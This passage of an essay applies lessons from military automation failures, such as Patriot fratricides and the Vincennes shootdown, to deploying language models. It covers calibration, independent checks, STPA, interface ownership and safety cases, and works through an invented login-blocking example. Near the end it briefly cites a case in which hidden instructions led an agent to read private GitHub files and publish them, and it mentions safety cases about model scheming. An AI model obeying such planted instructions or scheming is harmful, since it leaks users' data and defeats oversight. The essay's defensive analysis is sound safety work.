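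They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Without the rules, the analysis quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data, but with them it found none among the sequences it searched. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the test covered a description of the system, not a working agent. The protection also depends on correct tags, and an appointment wrongly tagged "no" would still be sent.

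A confidence score has a similar weakness, because a model can produce one even when it is meaningless. A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten labels with that score are right, and someone has to check this on the kind of input the model will receive. In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic suggests showing military operators the likely error in a score alongside the score. When a program uses the score without an operator, its developer must also decide what the program does at each level of confidence. Sending every doubtful case to a person works only if such cases are few because, as Doshi and colleagues warn, people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to them and stop paying attention.

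### Make confirming checks independent

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries with the same kind of radar and software seemed to confirm each other's false report of a missile. Using a second language model to check the first can give the same false reassurance, since models often choose the same wrong answer. McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, and they are especially sceptical of proposals to use one AI system to show that another is safe.

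A better check uses different evidence. For example, a program can run code to test whether it works, or send the account holder a message asking whether a login was theirs.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that shared errors matter more for machines than for people because thousands of copies of one autonomous weapon could make exactly the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Copies of a popular language model could also make the same mistake at once, because many companies may be running the same version.

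Full independence is difficult and sometimes impossible to achieve, but a check can be worth using without it. A second model that catches half of the first one's errors still halves the harm. Treating it as fully independent is dangerous, though, so anyone making a safety argument has to state what the safeguards have in common. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found this gap in their own trial safety case for a coding agent. They had claimed that four properties were jointly enough to keep the agent safe, but had not ruled out that all four could fail for the same reason.

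### Test the whole exchange in use

The ground check of the Tornado's transponder could not show whether a Patriot battery would recognise the jet an hour later. An earlier Patriot failure shows that conditions of use matter too. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Ding writes that Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but had not made it a priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

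For a language model, testing the whole exchange means running the model with its actual tools and permissions and the actual program that uses its output, then introducing faults on purpose. Testers can disconnect a database, delay a reply or change a date format, and see what the program does.

Hazard analysis helps testers choose which failures to introduce. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's view of safety as control to each command in a system. The analyst asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, wrong or mistimed, or if it lasts too long. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method of this kind.

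STPA need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Knowing about these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made in hindsight and the study concerned the services' reliability, not language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is more relevant because it applies STPA to a safety tool that uses a language model. It identifies a hazard in which the tool emails a report before anyone has resolved the errors its checks found. This could happen even with the model, the checks and the email function all working, if nothing blocked the email until the errors were resolved.

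No test can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model or everything it might reply. Doshi and colleagues therefore recommend agents with narrow tasks, because developers can state more precisely what such an agent must never do. The lesson applies well to an agent that reschedules meetings and much less well to one that can do anything on a user's computer.

### Give every interface an owner

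When the Army's liaison officer in Operation Provide Comfort lost his position in a reorganisation, nobody took over the link between the two headquarters. An interface needs a named person who hears about changes on both sides, can repeat the tests and can switch the connection off.

Changes are easy to miss when a name stays the same. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. In one reconstruction Ding describes, the ship's Aegis system automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and by the time the crew asked about the old number, the computer had assigned it to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This may explain why several of the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending, though other explanations exist.

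A model's name can also come to refer to a different model. If a program always requests a supplier's latest model, an update can change the program's results without anyone editing it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a related hazard, in which two outputs come from different model versions and nobody notices. Barrett and colleagues address this by tying the claims in their trial case to one version. After any update, the coding agent would lose permission to add code to the company's products until the company validated the new version.

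However, the owner may have little power over the other side. A small company cannot stop its supplier from retiring a model or make it explain what changed, and a long validation could delay an update that fixes a security problem. Even within one company, the owner needs to know which rules to enforce. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it an open question how developers should set, approve and revise safety requirements for agents. An owner can at least keep tests to run on each new version and a way to operate without the model.

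### An invented example: blocking suspicious logins

Suppose a company handles 200,000 logins a day, each to a different account. A language model reads a record of each login, including the user's permissions from a staff directory, and labels the login "normal" or "unauthorised". A program immediately blocks the account if the label is "unauthorised".

On a typical day there are 50 real intrusions, and the model catches them all. It also gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other logins, or about 200. The program therefore blocks about 250 accounts, about 200 of them wrongly, even though the model labels 99.9% of logins correctly. Most of the blocks are wrong because honest users vastly outnumber intruders, just as most silent aircraft are friendly when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy ones.

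If a fault in the directory leaves 2% of lookups empty, and the model treats an empty permissions field as "unauthorised", the program blocks about 4,000 more accounts, almost all of them wrongly. The model may be following its instructions exactly, since a user with no permissions should not be logging in.

The table shows how different safeguards would change these numbers. It assumes that:

- 20 of the 200 false alarms come with high confidence, as do 45 of the 50 real intrusions and every label based on an empty field;
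- a second model catches every intrusion but repeats half of the first model's false alarms;
- 95% of honest users, and no intruders, can enter a code sent to their phone.

| Safeguard | Wrong blocks on a normal day | Extra wrong blocks during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4,000 |
| Record a failed lookup as "unknown" and do not block on it | 200 | 0 |
| Block only high-confidence cases and send the rest to staff | 20 | 4,000 |
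| Require a second model to agree, using the same record | 100 | 4,000 |
| Send a code to the user's phone before blocking | 10 | 200 |
| Send the code, but keep phone numbers in the same directory | 10 | 4,000 |
| Alert an owner, who stops the program after 500 blocks | 200 | About 300 |

Defining the missing answer removes the largest error but not the ordinary false alarms. It also leaves 4,000 logins a day that need some other check, and on average one of them is a real intrusion. The confidence rule prevents most of the ordinary mistakes, but staff must review 185 cases a day. It does not help with the fault, because the model's wrong answers there have high confidence.

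The phone code is the only safeguard in the table that greatly reduces both figures. But if the company keeps the phone numbers in the faulty directory, the check fails at the same time as the lookup it is supposed to confirm.

Testing is not in the table because it changes nothing until someone acts on the results, but it could still find the problem before launch. If testers ran 1,000 ordinary logins through the model, they would see about one false alarm. If they repeated the test with the directory disconnected, the program would try to block nearly all 1,000 accounts.

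The owner's limit of 500 would stop the program in under three hours if logins were spread evenly over the day. Someone would then have to catch the roughly 44 remaining intrusions another way. If a model update only doubled the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, the program would wrongly block 400 accounts a day, but its total of 450 blocks would stay below the limit. To detect the increase, the owner would have to learn about the update and measure the rate again.

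### What a safety case can cover

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies established safety practice to advanced AI, describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The context is essential because the risks depend on it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which poses different risks around frail people in a care home than around maintenance staff in a factory.

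In the login example, the model's developer could honestly claim a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But the number of people who lose access to their accounts also depends on what the directory returns when it fails and whether the program blocks accounts or only alerts someone. A developer who has never seen the system that uses the model's output cannot make an argument about either.

Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reuse a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind had argued that its models could not cause severe harm through scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend). A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people.

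The published case did not apply to RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. It also seemed to concern only harms above about $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Its authors and reviewers had also raised objections that remained unresolved. The team first narrowed its plan to a coding agent for product developers, then to a more modest decision about whether to invest in further controls and evidence.

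This was a role-play with no real deployment, and Barrett had also led the earlier review of Google DeepMind's case, so it cannot show how often developers' safety cases fail to transfer. But the mismatches in oversight and acceptable harm do not depend on the team's opinion of the case, and many other customers would face them.

One response is to write a separate safety case for each deployment. This is the most accurate option because it can cover that deployment's actual tools, permissions and faults. It is also the most expensive, and many companies that use language models have neither safety engineers nor detailed information about the model. A separate safety case makes most sense where a mistake could injure someone or cause a large loss.

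The developer could also publish the conditions under which its claims hold. Barrett and colleagues recommend this and point out that suppliers of railway and car components already do it. The developer would also describe known ways the model fails and state which version its test results apply to. For the login model, one condition might be that every record contains a completed directory lookup.

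McDermid and colleagues are less optimistic about analysing a component without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit to a single wheel or to a whole axle. Covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. Published conditions may therefore be too vague to help or too narrow for most customers. A customer can still use them to spot assumptions that its own system does not meet.

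Legislators can also divide responsibility between the parties. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes how European law does this. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to competent people with real authority. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and widens the set of businesses that can be liable for them.

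*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out further duties that lawmakers could place on the original developer when other companies modify its model. They could require the developer to share information about the model's capabilities and limits, to monitor modifications, or to restrict some of them. Sharing information is the least intrusive option and would be the most useful to a company writing its own safety case.

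Dividing responsibility gives each party a reason to act, but it does not make anyone examine the whole system. On the AWACS in 1994, the controllers and the surveillance section each thought the other was responsible for unknown aircraft in the no-fly zone. The three responses therefore work best together. The developer's stated conditions give the customer information it could not get alone, the customer tests its own deployment against those conditions, and the law or a contract settles who must report changes and who pays for mistakes. For a low-risk use, such as sorting support tickets, stated conditions and a few tests may be enough.

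### How far the comparison goes

Several writers have drawn lessons from Patriot for newer technology. Hawley rejects in advance the reply "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply". In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official rules require. Scharre called this problem "the illusion of human judgment" when talking about a driver using a car's autopilot, and Breaking Defense (2017) applied the phrase to the Patriot crews. Both points concern people who are supposed to be watching, so they apply better to Grigorev, who approved a destructive command, than to a program with no human reader.

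Scharre calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", which are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect each other too quickly for people to intervene. Ding accepts that this may describe the false missile tracks, but argues that many of Patriot's other problems were known and preventable. He blames a development process that took advice from users only when it was too late to change the design. He expects AI to bring new risks but considers past military software a good foundation for understanding them. Ding's view is more useful for language models, because developers can plan for failed lookups and model updates even if they cannot predict every interaction.

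Other comparisons are much looser. New Lines Magazine linked the 2026 losses over Kuwait to the dangers of AI before anyone had established their cause. Ruzic contrasts AI errors, which would repeat wherever the same model runs, with a 2003 failure that he places in "a single battery's identification system". But the failed transponder was on the Tornado, and the broad missile criteria were not unique to one battery.

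*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) casts doubt on comparisons between business and war, arguing that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favourable institutional conditions that war may not offer. The paper warns against expecting commercial successes to carry over to the battlefield, but its argument also suggests that the danger in an office may be smaller than military failures indicate. A company can record every exchange and repeat a test thousands of times, which no Patriot crew could do.

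Language models are harder to make safe in other ways. An IFF reply can take only a limited number of forms, while a model can write almost anything. The text a model reads can also change what it does, whereas a false IFF reply can mislead an interrogator but can't give it new instructions. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which hidden instructions caused an agent to read private files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and publish their contents.

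Unlike a transponder, a model can also ask a question, such as which of a customer's two recent orders to refund. This only helps if the system receiving the model's output can pass the question on. If that system accepts only a completed refund form, either it will reject the question as badly formatted or the developer will have forced the model to fill in the form with a guess.

The biggest advantage over missile systems is time. Scharre notes that people can manage unexpected failures if a system gives them enough time to react. A missile leaves very little, but a program can hold a payment overnight or keep deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does. A delay is useful only if someone checks the pending actions before it ends. Barrett and colleagues list the problem of AI acting faster than its overseers can respond as unresolved. Some actions cannot be undone, such as emailing a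 private diagnosis to colleagues. Even a block that staff can lift in five minutes may do lasting harm if it locks a nurse out of a patient's records during an emergency.
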